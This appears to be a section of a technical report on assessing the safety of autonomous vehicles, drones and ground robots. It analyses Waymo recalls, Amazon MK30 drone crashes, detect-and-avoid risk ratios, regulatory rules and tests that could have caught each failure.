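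Low camera resolution is unlikely to explain the collisions at low speed. A car at 15 km/h needs about 3.3 metres to stop, and at that distance a chain 2 cm thick covers 11 pixels in the camera assumed earlier. But a horizontal chain can hang between two of a lidar's stacked beams, and the proof for the simple back-up detector holds only if two beams hit the obstacle. Testers could have strung chains across a track at different heights, against light and dark backgrounds, and driven the car at them until it failed. Given sixteen collisions in two years, they would probably have found a failure within a few runs.

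Waymo says it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its investigation. It had installed the new software in every car by 26 December 2024, but decided on the recall only on 1 May 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". Recall counts can therefore reflect problems from months earlier rather than a fleet's current performance.

### School buses

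American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished. Waymo's cars stopped, but some set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software also has a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way.

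The car detected the bus and at first responded correctly. It then mispredicted what the bus would do, and the planner ranked a courtesy above a legal duty to wait. Each component might have seemed sound when tested separately, since the priority rule was old and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average.

Closed-loop simulation of the complete software could have shown before release that Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. The first known case occurred on 22 September 2025, soon after Waymo had deployed the release broadly, and police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that period. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles (an assumption), police issued one citation for about every 1,200 encounters.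 By the rule of three, about 3,600 simulated stops would have had a 95 per cent chance of showing the fault at least once, and a simulator could easily run that many. Fewer would probably have been enough, because police do not cite every violation. However, the simulated bus would have had to stay stopped long enough for the planner to switch from waiting to driving on, and a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

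Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, wrote to the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* about a letter from the Austin school district documenting 19 illegal passes. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and Topka asked whether the company had done so and whether a suitable fix existed. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, both after the correction.

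NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall worked, on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. It covers 2,895 cars. The agency says most of the reported incidents came after Waymo's repair, and it wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The later incidents may have a different cause from the one Waymo repaired. Its update stopped the software from putting priority vehicles ahead of the duty to wait, which would not help if, for instance, a car failed to detect the flashing lights.

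Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Several months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The article also mentions a driverless car in Austin that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo stated that the recalled behaviour caused no collisions, but this does not rule out near misses.

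Approval before the service began would not have caught this defect, because the behaviour appeared years later with a routine release. Approval could have caught it only if the authority had required the developer to test every new version in the same fixed set of situations governed by traffic law, including some with school buses.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The car detected the hazard but responded to it incorrectly.

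Waymo does not explain why the software was designed to slow down rather than stop on faster roads. One plausible reason is that puddles are far more common than floods, and a car that stops in a fast lane for every puddle will eventually be hit from behind. A camera also cannot easily measure the depth of muddy water. About 30 cm of moving water can carry away a small car, but it may look the same as 5 cm from above.

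A tester could have found the problem without any images by giving the planner a list of objects that included a flooded lane of unknown depth and checking whether the car stopped before reaching it. With the braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at 40 mph on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop, so the same test could have shown how early the water has to appear on the list. A guide-word session would also have identified this case if the analysts had asked what the planner does with a correct but uncertain report.

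As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes from the day of the incident to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. These limits depend on the accuracy of the forecast and the list of roads. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April limits had been too loose. According to the May filing, the final remedy was still in development. NHTSA required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

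### Freeway work zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, then began updating its software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, as it reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

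In Phoenix the software did not recognise the closure signs, a failure of seeing or interpreting. The works were planned in advance, so a daily comparison of the cars' maps with the road authority's closure list could have warned the fleet without any camera. For the Bay Area, Waymo's report to NHTSA gives two causes, which may have occurred together. The software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, a failure of acting, or it did not recognise that the car was in a work zone, a failure of interpreting.

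A car can detect every cone and still enter a closed lane, because only the row as a whole marks the closure. On a 65 mph road, US federal guidance lets road crews place cones up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart along a closed lane. A car at 30 mph takes about three seconds to cover that distance, which is long enough to change lanes. A planner that treats the cones as separate obstacles will treat each gap as an opening, and may steer into it when a vehicle ahead brakes sharply. A simulation or track trial could reveal this failure, but it would need both a coned-off lane and a hazard in the open one.

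Seven entries in one day also show how a fleet's errors differ from those of human drivers. The cars ran the same software, so once one had misjudged the layout, the next was likely to do the same. The seven entries are therefore weaker evidence about the general failure rate than seven independent mistakes would be, but shared errors make a fleet more dangerous to a road crew. CBS News describes a couple whose car drove through a construction zone in May, past signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit. One of the passengers said the car had sped up.

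Waymo's June update was meant to help its cars recognise work zones better, give those zones more weight against other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. The company also expanded the help that remote staff can give a car that has entered a closure. That is a sensible backup, but if a remote worker needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres in that time.

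### The November 2026 recalls and the California freeway ban

According to Rivers, the new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If those are all the entries since Waymo returned to freeways, its cars went 14 weeks without an incident and then had eight in 37 days. At the autumn rate, 14 weeks without an incident would have been practically impossible, so something had probably changed. The cause could have been a software release, more roadworks, or driving on new roads after Waymo enlarged its Californian service area in August. Whatever the cause, three months without an incident were not enough to show that the June correction would keep working.

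The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to ban driverless operation on all California freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the two incidents that the department cited. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back traffic to clear the road ahead. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. The recall documents describe three incidents on 9 November, which are evidently separate from these unless one of the dates is wrong.

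The traffic break is a clear failure of interpretation. The patrol cars were large, close and brightly lit, and the software must have detected them in order to pass them. But it lacked the rule that nobody may overtake them during a traffic break. A list of legal situations drawn up with the police would have included traffic breaks, and a track trial needs only two cars with flashing lights.

The second November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The software interpreted the signal correctly and then lost it, much as Uber's software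 in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. The guide word "intermittent" covers this failure. A trial in which a van passes between the car and a person giving hand signals would have been inexpensive. Waymo finished updating the fleet with the correction on 6 November, before the recall became public.

Waymo was still working on a correction for closed lanes when it announced both recalls on 20 November. In the meantime, it had taken its cars off freeways in every US market.

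Waymo told Engadget that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it had paused freeway driving elsewhere "to evaluate our performance" (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). According to Potter, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and cited its record of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo says the recalls are meant to improve how its system handles closed lanes and manual traffic control (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

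The crash record covers only surface streets, so it does not address the concern about freeways. "Isolated" is also hard to reconcile with 24 reported entries in seven months, and the DMV points out that the latest ones came after corrective action. Waymo is right that nobody was hurt, but with so few entries that gives little assurance. By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight, and the people in a closed lane are often on foot.

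The ban stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, including around emergency vehicles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need its cars to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any. It is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, and those runs can count towards the total if it records what the software was about to do whenever a specialist takes over. Fifty cars that each pass five closures a night would reach 3,000 in 12 nights, but the closures would have to differ in layout, lighting and traffic, because fifty cars passing the same row of cones are closer to one test than to fifty.

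## Assessment of drones

A drone has to detect other aircraft, fixed obstacles such as wires and cranes, and whatever is beneath it when it lands or drops a parcel. Good results on one of these tasks are little evidence of good results on the others, because the tasks are difficult for different reasons. Distant aircraft and thin wires are hard to see, while a child in a garden is easy to see but moves in ways that are hard to predict.

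Amazon's delivery drone, the MK30, takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on wings at about 30 m/s and weighs up to 37 kg. On 21 February 2025 Amazon tested its fallback manoeuvre, the "safe contingent landing", at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. Testers put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended and hit the cart. It stopped on the ground, then climbed without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure to keep clear of the cart. The flight would have passed a test of aircraft detection alone, but the detection triggered a manoeuvre that needed a clear landing area.

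### The risk ratio

Assessors judge detect-and-avoid by how many near collisions it prevents:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

Both counts come from the same set of encounters. Aviation standards define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other.

Suppose a simulator runs 10,000 encounters between a drone and a light aircraft, and 400 end in a near collision if the drone does nothing. With the avoidance system on, 60 of those 400 still do. In another 12 encounters, the system causes a near collision by steering the drone into the path of an aircraft it would have passed safely. The risk ratio is (60 + 12) / 400 = 0.18. Replaying only the 400 dangerous encounters would give 0.15, because it would leave out the 12 near collisions that the system causes.

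Two documents set widely used limits. ASTM F3442, a standard from ASTM International, covers small drones that must avoid crewed aircraft. European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but not risky enough to need a fully certified aircraft.

| Document | Situation | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3442 | The other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio | 0.18 |
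| ASTM F3442 | The other aircraft does not | 0.30 |
| SORA | Low flight over countryside, uncontrolled airspace | 0.66 |
| SORA | Low flight over towns or in controlled airspace | 0.33 |
| SORA | Airspace around busy airports | 0.10 |

SORA sets no limit where crewed aircraft almost never fly. ASTM F3442 adds looser limits, 0.40 and 0.50, for coming within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, so that a system cannot meet the standard by swerving at the last moment.

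Detection and the manoeuvre that follows both have to work, as with a run-time monitor and its fallback manoeuvre. With 80 per cent detection and 90 per cent successful manoeuvres, the ratio is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. This leaves only 0.02 under the 0.30 limit for risk that the system itself adds. Around a busy airport, the detection rate and the manoeuvre success rate would both have to be about 95 per cent.

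A risk ratio of 0.30 means that the drone still has 30 per cent of the near collisions it would have had without the system. If it moves to an area with ten times the air traffic, it will have roughly ten times as many near collisions. SORA accounts for this by requiring a lower ratio in busier airspace. Neither set of limits restricts how often the drone manoeuvres to avoid something that is not there.

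Showing that a system meets these limits takes far fewer trials than the 300,000 encounters needed to show a miss rate of one in 100,000. In encounters that would otherwise end in a near collision, nine successes in a row are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the ratio is at most 0.30, and 29 are enough for 0.10. The difficulty is choosing encounters with the right mix of angles, speeds and backgrounds.

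### Flight tests of a camera-only system

Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, tested a camera-only system built at Carnegie Mellon University. Its 1.6 kg payload carries six cameras and a computer. The software aligns two successive images to remove the drone's own movement, and a neural network then searches them for aircraft and estimates the distance of each. A second network discards false detections. A tracker combines the remaining ones into a position and speed, and passes these to a controller that calculates

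h = c + Dⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ

Here d is the distance to the other aircraft, D is the smallest distance allowed, ḋ is the rate at which d changes, and c, n and k are constants that the researchers tuned. The value of h rises as the other aircraft gets closer and is higher when the gap is closing fast. The controller makes the smallest change to the planned speed and heading that keeps h below zero.

The researchers simulated 12,000 encounters in ten kinds of weather and light, and flew a smaller number with real drones as intruders. Every encounter would have broken the separation limit if the drone had kept to its plan:

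| Test | Encounters | Violations with ViSafe | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, intruder above the horizon | 6,000 | 605 | 0.10 |
| Simulation, intruder below the horizon | 6,000 | 5,466 | 0.91 |
| Flights, intruder above the horizon | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Flights, intruder below the horizon | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Flights, head-on at 144 km/h | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flights, second test site | 3 | 0 | 0 |

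In two of the flight scenarios, the published near-collision probability and risk ratio disagree, so the violation counts are the better guide.

An intruder below the horizon appears in front of fields and trees that change quickly as the drone moves, and the system fails to keep a steady track of it. Kapoor and colleagues also suspect that the network learned shortcuts from its training data. The overall risk ratio therefore depends on the share of intruders that appear above the horizon. Based on the simulated figures, a drone would meet the 0.30 limit only if that share were at least three-quarters. That may be realistic for a drone flying at 60 metres among light aircraft at 150 metres, but not for one that meets helicopters taking off or drones flying below it.

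These ratios also cannot be compared directly with the limits in the standards, because Kapoor and colleagues do not give the distance that counted as a violation. In the flights with ViSafe, the average closest distance in each scenario was between 39 and 72 metres. That may be enough between two small drones, but it is well below the 152 metres that the standard uses for crewed aircraft. An encounter with a crewed aircraft at that distance would count as a near collision unless the height difference was more than 30 metres.

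The researchers calculate that the system reliably detects a small six-rotor drone at 287 metres and a larger winged one at 525 metres, which leaves 14 and 13 seconds at the speeds flown. They derived these ranges from earlier tests of the same detector with a Bell 407 helicopter, in which an aircraft had to span about 14 pixels to be detected reliably, and did not measure them in the flights. The same calculation gives a range of about 700 metres for the helicopter. An aircraft of that size closing at 70 m/s would leave the drone 10 seconds, half of the 20 assumed in the earlier example. The cameras cover 220 degrees, so the system cannot detect a faster aircraft approaching from behind.

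Kapoor and colleagues argue that their simulation gives a conservative estimate, because the real flights went better. The flights are too few to show this. If the true failure rate above the horizon were 10 per cent, as in the simulation, six flights in a row would succeed more than half the time. The researchers acknowledge that the controller's mathematical guarantee holds only if the cameras never miss an aircraft. The guarantee also assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

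### Datasets and false alarms

ViSafe trained its detector on Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking dataset, which has 164 hours of images taken from aircraft during planned encounters with other aircraft. Most of the labelled aircraft are between several hundred metres and about two kilometres away. The 2023 AVOIDDS dataset has 72,000 rendered images with varied weather, lighting and positions of the intruder aircraft. TartanAviation has images of aircraft around two American airfields, along with radio speech and recorded flight paths.

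Amazon's 2021 public competition, which used the company's dataset, allowed entrants one false alarm every two hours. ViSafe examines images from two cameras eight times a second, or 57,600 images an hour, so it could raise at most one false alarm in 115,200 images under that limit. Kapoor and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but they write that false detections can disrupt the controller, and they added filtering to suppress them.

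Even this budget of one false alarm every two hours allows many false alarms across a large fleet. Amazon flies nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, according to CNN. If each flight lasts 12 minutes (an assumption), the fleet would have about 600 false alarms a day. If a false alarm makes the drone land, as the drone overhead did at Pendleton, the safety of those 600 landings depends on how well the drone checks the ground.

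### The two crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, two MK30s shut down their propellers in the air at the Pendleton range and fell to the ground, one from 66 metres and the other four minutes later from 56 metres. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a Bloomberg article that draws on NTSB documents, reports that faulty lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as having landed. It adds that a recent software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

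The article describes light rain during the flights, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause statement for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, cites an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and mentions neither rain nor lidar. The wrong altitude and the software update are therefore well established, but the trigger remains uncertain.

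Amazon's previous drone had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the software registered a landing only if at least two of three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, agreed. Under that rule, one false lidar reading at 66 metres would not have been enough to register a landing. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. A spokesperson called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. Amazon says it has found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now uses several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. It does not explain how these inputs work, so outsiders cannot check whether they fail independently.

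An assessor can identify the missing tests without settling the dispute over rain. Engineers could have replayed recorded lidar data from wet, dusty and dry flights through the old and new software and compared the altitudes. A check on how fast the altitude reading changed might also have helped. If the reading dropped from 66 metres to zero within a tenth of a second, the drone would have had to fall at 660 m/s or more. A second drone, or a second lidar with the same software, would have offered little protection, since both aircraft failed within minutes of each other.

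Dust posed a similar problem in the Arizona desert. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 because dust there could distort the altitude readings, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude system in March.

### A crane on the route

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA* (2025), which reproduces the NTSB's account of both collisions, gives these times:

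| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane, which is now standing still |

The planned route was at about 200 feet (61 metres), and the crane's operator estimated that its tip was at 197 feet. Amazon scanned for obstacles twice a day, so a crane raised in the route after the morning scan could go unnoticed until about midday. Official records might not have included the crane, because American rules generally require notice to the FAA only for structures more than 200 feet tall.

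The most important missing fact is what the drones' sensors detected. The record of the first flight ends about 46 metres before the crane, or 1.5 seconds at cruising speed, with the drone still at 200 feet. The crane's operator estimated that the impacts happened at 150 to 165 feet. Either the estimate is wrong or the drone descended in the last second and a half, perhaps to avoid the crane. The second drone dropped from 200 to 60 feet in four seconds, but its last recorded position was beyond the crane on its eastward course, so it was probably falling after the impact.

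Poor visibility was not the cause. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of the agency's records, lists daylight, calm wind, no cloud ceiling and ten miles of visibility. The boom's size is not an obvious explanation either. A drone needs about 105 metres to stop from 30 m/s with the 5 m/s² braking assumed earlier, and at that distance a boom one metre wide would span 17 pixels in the camera from the earlier examples. A drone in winged flight would have to turn or climb instead, which may take more or less distance than stopping.

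CNN reports that Amazon said after an internal review that it was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their technology. Amazon added better visual inspections to look for cranes and other moving obstructions. If the technology worked as designed, the design did not reliably keep a drone clear of a crane on its route, and safety that morning depended on the scan. This would be a functional insufficiency under the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. More inspections make such a collision less likely, but even with hourly scans, a new crane would go unnoticed for half an hour on average.

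The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data ended. The NTSB's account does not include when Amazon learned of the first collision. An operator can prevent a repeat by holding all flights on a route as soon as one drone on it stops sending data, whatever the reason. Assessors can test this rule without a crane by switching off a drone's data link mid-route and measuring how long the operator takes to stop departures.

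### Cables over gardens

On a delivery, the MK30 hovers about 4 metres above the garden and drops the parcel. It then climbs vertically and rejoins its planned route, according to ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), prepared for an FAA review. In two known cases it hit a cable on the way up.

In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, an internet cable caught one of the six propellers of an Amazon delivery drone. The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* describes video footage of the motors then shutting down and the drone making a controlled descent. Amazon said "This was not a crash", arguing that the drone had performed its contingent landing as designed. Amazon itself reported the strike to the FAA and paid for the repair, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes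 internet cable* (2025). The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not.

The fallback worked less well in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, on 20 November 2026. After making a delivery, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. The customer told a local television station he had seen that the drone was under the wire and would come up beneath it. The drone ended up on a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, it also became entangled in power lines. Amazon said that incidents are extremely rare and that it uses its findings to improve the service. The FAA is investigating, and by 23 November the NTSB had not decided whether to do so.

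Nobody has published what the drones' sensors detected in either case. A drone that descends and climbs in exactly the same column of air would hit the wire on the way down, so each drone may have drifted sideways while hovering, or passed close to the wire without touching it. Either way, it began climbing vertically as though the space above it were clear. A map made from satellite pictures would probably not show a cable a centimetre thick. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, Michael Healander, whose company coordinates drone traffic for Amazon and others, mentions poorly mapped locations and suggests "more detection on the aircraft itself".

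Detecting such a cable is easier during a climb than in cruising flight. A drone climbing at an assumed 3 m/s can stop within about 2.4 metres, and a wire 1 cm thick would span 7 or 8 pixels at that distance if a camera pointed upwards. An ordinary camera could easily detect the wire at this speed, whereas detecting it at 15 m/s requires a very narrow lens. Amazon claims that the MK30 can avoid obstacles missing from satellite images, such as clotheslines. However, a clothesline is below the drone as it descends, so avoiding one does not show that the drone checks overhead before it climbs.

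In a suitable trial, testers would string cables of several thicknesses above a garden, let the drone descend beside them, push it a metre sideways while it hovers, and record whether it climbs. They should repeat the trial against grey sky, trees and low sun. They should also deliberately damage a propeller, because the contingent landing worked in Waco but ended on a roof in Huntington Woods.

Rare failures happen regularly at Amazon's scale. If a cable strike happened once in 300,000 deliveries, a fleet making 6,000 deliveries a day would have one every 50 days. Showing from experience that the rate is no higher would take 900,000 deliveries without a strike, or five months at that pace. The count of strikes would have to include those like the one in Waco, which the NTSB classed as a "non-action event".

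### People under the drone

Bouyssounouse and Ippolito calculate the risk a drone poses to people on the ground, taking into account the error of its stereo cameras. Their method uses that error to estimate the range of positions where a detected person might be. It widens the range over time, faster for a running child than for an adult cyclist, and does the same for the drone's predicted path. The chance of a collision at each moment is the chance that the person's and the drone's positions overlap. If the software cannot distinguish a child from a dog, it calculates the risk for both and weights each by its probability.

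At 30 metres, the distance measured by two cameras of the kind assumed earlier, 20 cm apart, can be wrong by up to 3 metres. A child running at 3 m/s in an unknown direction adds 3 metres of uncertainty every second. The drone takes 10 seconds to descend 30 metres at 3 m/s, and by then the child could be anywhere within 30 metres of where the cameras first detected them. A more accurate camera therefore helps for only about the first second, and after that the drone's safety depends on checking repeatedly throughout the descent. Bouyssounouse and Ippolito likewise find that uncertainty about people's intentions soon outweighs any sensor error.

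An assessor should therefore not accept a single scan of the landing area at the start of the descent. A better trial is to move a dummy into the area when the drone is 20, 10 and 5 metres above the ground, both from behind a shed or tree and across open grass, and to record how far above the dummy the drone stops.

The method uses maps of where people tend to be, such as bus stops and playgrounds, to allow for people the cameras fail to detect. If 100 people per square kilometre are outdoors, a falling drone strikes an area of 5 square metres, and the cameras miss one person in 100, the chance that an undetected person is at the point of impact is one in 200,000. But people come outside to watch a delivery. If someone is standing in the 100 square metres around the drop point in one delivery out of ten, the chance rises to one in 20,000, a tenfold increase that a map of average population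 would not show.

Two simplifications make the calculated risk too low. The method assumes that people ignore the drone, although a child or a dog may run towards it. It also treats the collision risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk for the whole flight path. A separate step correctly adds up the risks when the drone passes two people at different times, but the method underestimates the risk when the drone hovers near one restless person for a minute, because the danger accumulates.

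SORA rates the risk to people on the ground more coarsely, using the population density under the route and the drone's size and speed. It requires stronger evidence as the rating rises, so an operator can reduce the evidence needed by flying around a crowded area. This does not help with delivery to a garden, where the customer is the person at risk.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight in the United States

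American rules normally require the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight. Amazon flies beyond that limit under special permissions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for such flights. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the research organisation CSIS, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to open up routine use in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, if the safety design is right.

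The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was due by 7 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). It was still under review on 3 December. Until the final text appears, the proposal is the best guide to what assessors will have to check.

The proposal would change what a drone needs to detect. A drone would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, which a small radio receiver can pick up. It would generally have the right of way over aircraft that do not broadcast, except in places such as the busiest airspace and the most densely populated areas. Most drones could then do without a camera system like ViSafe. Instead, the pilot of an older aeroplane, a glider or a balloon would have to avoid the drone, which may be only about 1.5 metres wide and is as hard for the pilot to spot as the aeroplane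 is for the drone.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, cited the Tolleson collisions in its response to the proposal. According to FLYING, it said that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes suggested that "a systemic problem exists". The collisions are fair evidence about Amazon's obstacle checks but weaker evidence about how drones avoid aircraft, a different task that often uses different sensors.

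Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, much as carmakers certify their own cars. One such standard, ASTM F3442, sets numerical limits for detecting and avoiding crewed aircraft. It does not cover wires, cranes or people on the ground, so a drone that cannot detect a cable could still meet it.

### Approving learned components in aircraft

Conventional aviation rules do not fit neural networks, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance, most fully in a 2024 paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 it proposed formal rules on trustworthy AI.

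EASA's guidance adds steps for machine-learned components to the usual development process. Developers define the conditions in which the neural network must work and collect data that cover them. After training, they test the network on data reserved for testing. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its output. In service, a monitor checks that the aircraft stays within the defined conditions.

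To apply these steps to ViSafe, its developers would first list aircraft below the horizon as a condition. In the data check, they would count how many training images show such aircraft at each distance and against each background. They would then have to add data or restrict the system to airspace where intruders appear against the sky. The steps do not include a pass mark, so the developers would still need a risk ratio to set one.

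The guidance is easier to apply to a detector that warns a pilot than to one that steers the drone by itself while one person supervises many flights. The amount of scrutiny also depends on the risk of the operation. Under SORA, operators can largely declare for themselves that a low-risk flight is safe, while EASA examines the drone's design when the risk is higher, and the highest risk levels require a certified aircraft.

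The industry bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that turns these ideas into a detailed process. It concentrates on networks that are trained in advance and do not change in service. This makes approval manageable, because the tested network is the one that flies. However, a retrained detector needs new evidence, and a company that updates its software every few weeks will have to automate much of that work. The altitude software around the network needs retesting after changes just as much, since the December 2024 crashes followed an ordinary software update.

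## Assessment of ground robots

Ground robots have little in common beyond driving on land. They use different surfaces, follow different rules and meet different people:

| Vehicle | Where it drives | Who may be in its way | What mainly protects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse truck | Smooth indoor floors | Trained workers | A laser scanner that stops the truck |
| Pavement delivery robot | Pavements and crossings | Anyone, including children and wheelchair users | Low weight and speed, help from remote staff |
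| Driverless tractor | Fields with ditches, crops and animals | Few people, sometimes hidden by the crop | Obstacle detection, a person who supervises |
| Mine haul truck | Private roads | Drivers and workers with permission to enter | Controlled access, position tracking |
| Military off-road vehicle | Unmapped ground | Soldiers and sometimes civilians | Varies with the mission |

An assessor mainly has to find out whether a vehicle used on rough ground can identify which ground it can cross. Warehouse floors are known to be passable, so the main concern there is whether the truck stops for people.

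### Ground that a vehicle can cross

Off the road, engineers estimate traversability, meaning whether a given vehicle can drive over a particular patch of ground. A detector that reports every object is of little use there, because grass, stones and slopes fill the image. *Verti-Arena* (2025), which describes an indoor test area with boulders, hills and vegetation, points out that an obstacle for one vehicle may be passable for another. Dense shrubs, for instance, can entangle wheels or damage sensors.

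The answer can also depend on speed. A wheel that crosses a gap of width w at speed v falls by roughly

drop = ½ · g · (w/v)²

where g is 9.8 m/s². (This ignores the suspension and the tilt of the vehicle.) Over a ditch 1 metre wide, the wheel drops 5 cm at 10 m/s and 1.2 metres at 2 m/s, so the fast vehicle clears the ditch and the slow one falls in.

*Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) tested software that takes this into account. In one trial, a ditch and a tall metal fence blocked the way to the goal. The vehicle accelerated and jumped the ditch, but the software treated the fence as impassable at every speed. With the planner set to imitate a slow vehicle, the vehicle drove around the ditch. In a second trial, with a natural ditch full of snow, the vehicle took 40 per cent as long as a comparison method that avoided the ditch.

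Braking, the usual fallback manoeuvre, is dangerous when the software drives a vehicle across a ditch at speed. If a run-time monitor raises an alarm just before the ditch and brakes the vehicle from 10 to 4 m/s, the wheel drops 31 cm instead of 5 cm. An assessor should therefore trigger alarms at several distances from the ditch and check that the vehicle either stops in time or continues at full speed.

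### Ditches and drop-offs

Vehicles moving at any appreciable speed often detect a ditch only when it is already within their stopping distance, according to *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020). A robot also has to distinguish a sheer drop from a ramp it could drive down, but from a distance both look like a gap in the data.

The researchers fill the gap with a "virtual surface" and update it as the robot approaches. The geometry limits how early this can distinguish a drop from a drivable slope. If a sensor at height h looks over an edge at distance R, the hidden ground must lie below the line of sight, so it slopes down at an angle of at least arctan(h/R). For a sensor 1 metre high, this minimum angle is only 3 degrees from 20 metres away, a slope nearly any robot could manage, and it reaches 30 degrees at 1.7 metres. A robot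 that can drive down slopes of up to 30 degrees therefore cannot rule out a ramp until it is 1.7 metres from the edge. With the off-road braking figures used earlier, it must approach at no more than 2 m/s to stop in time.

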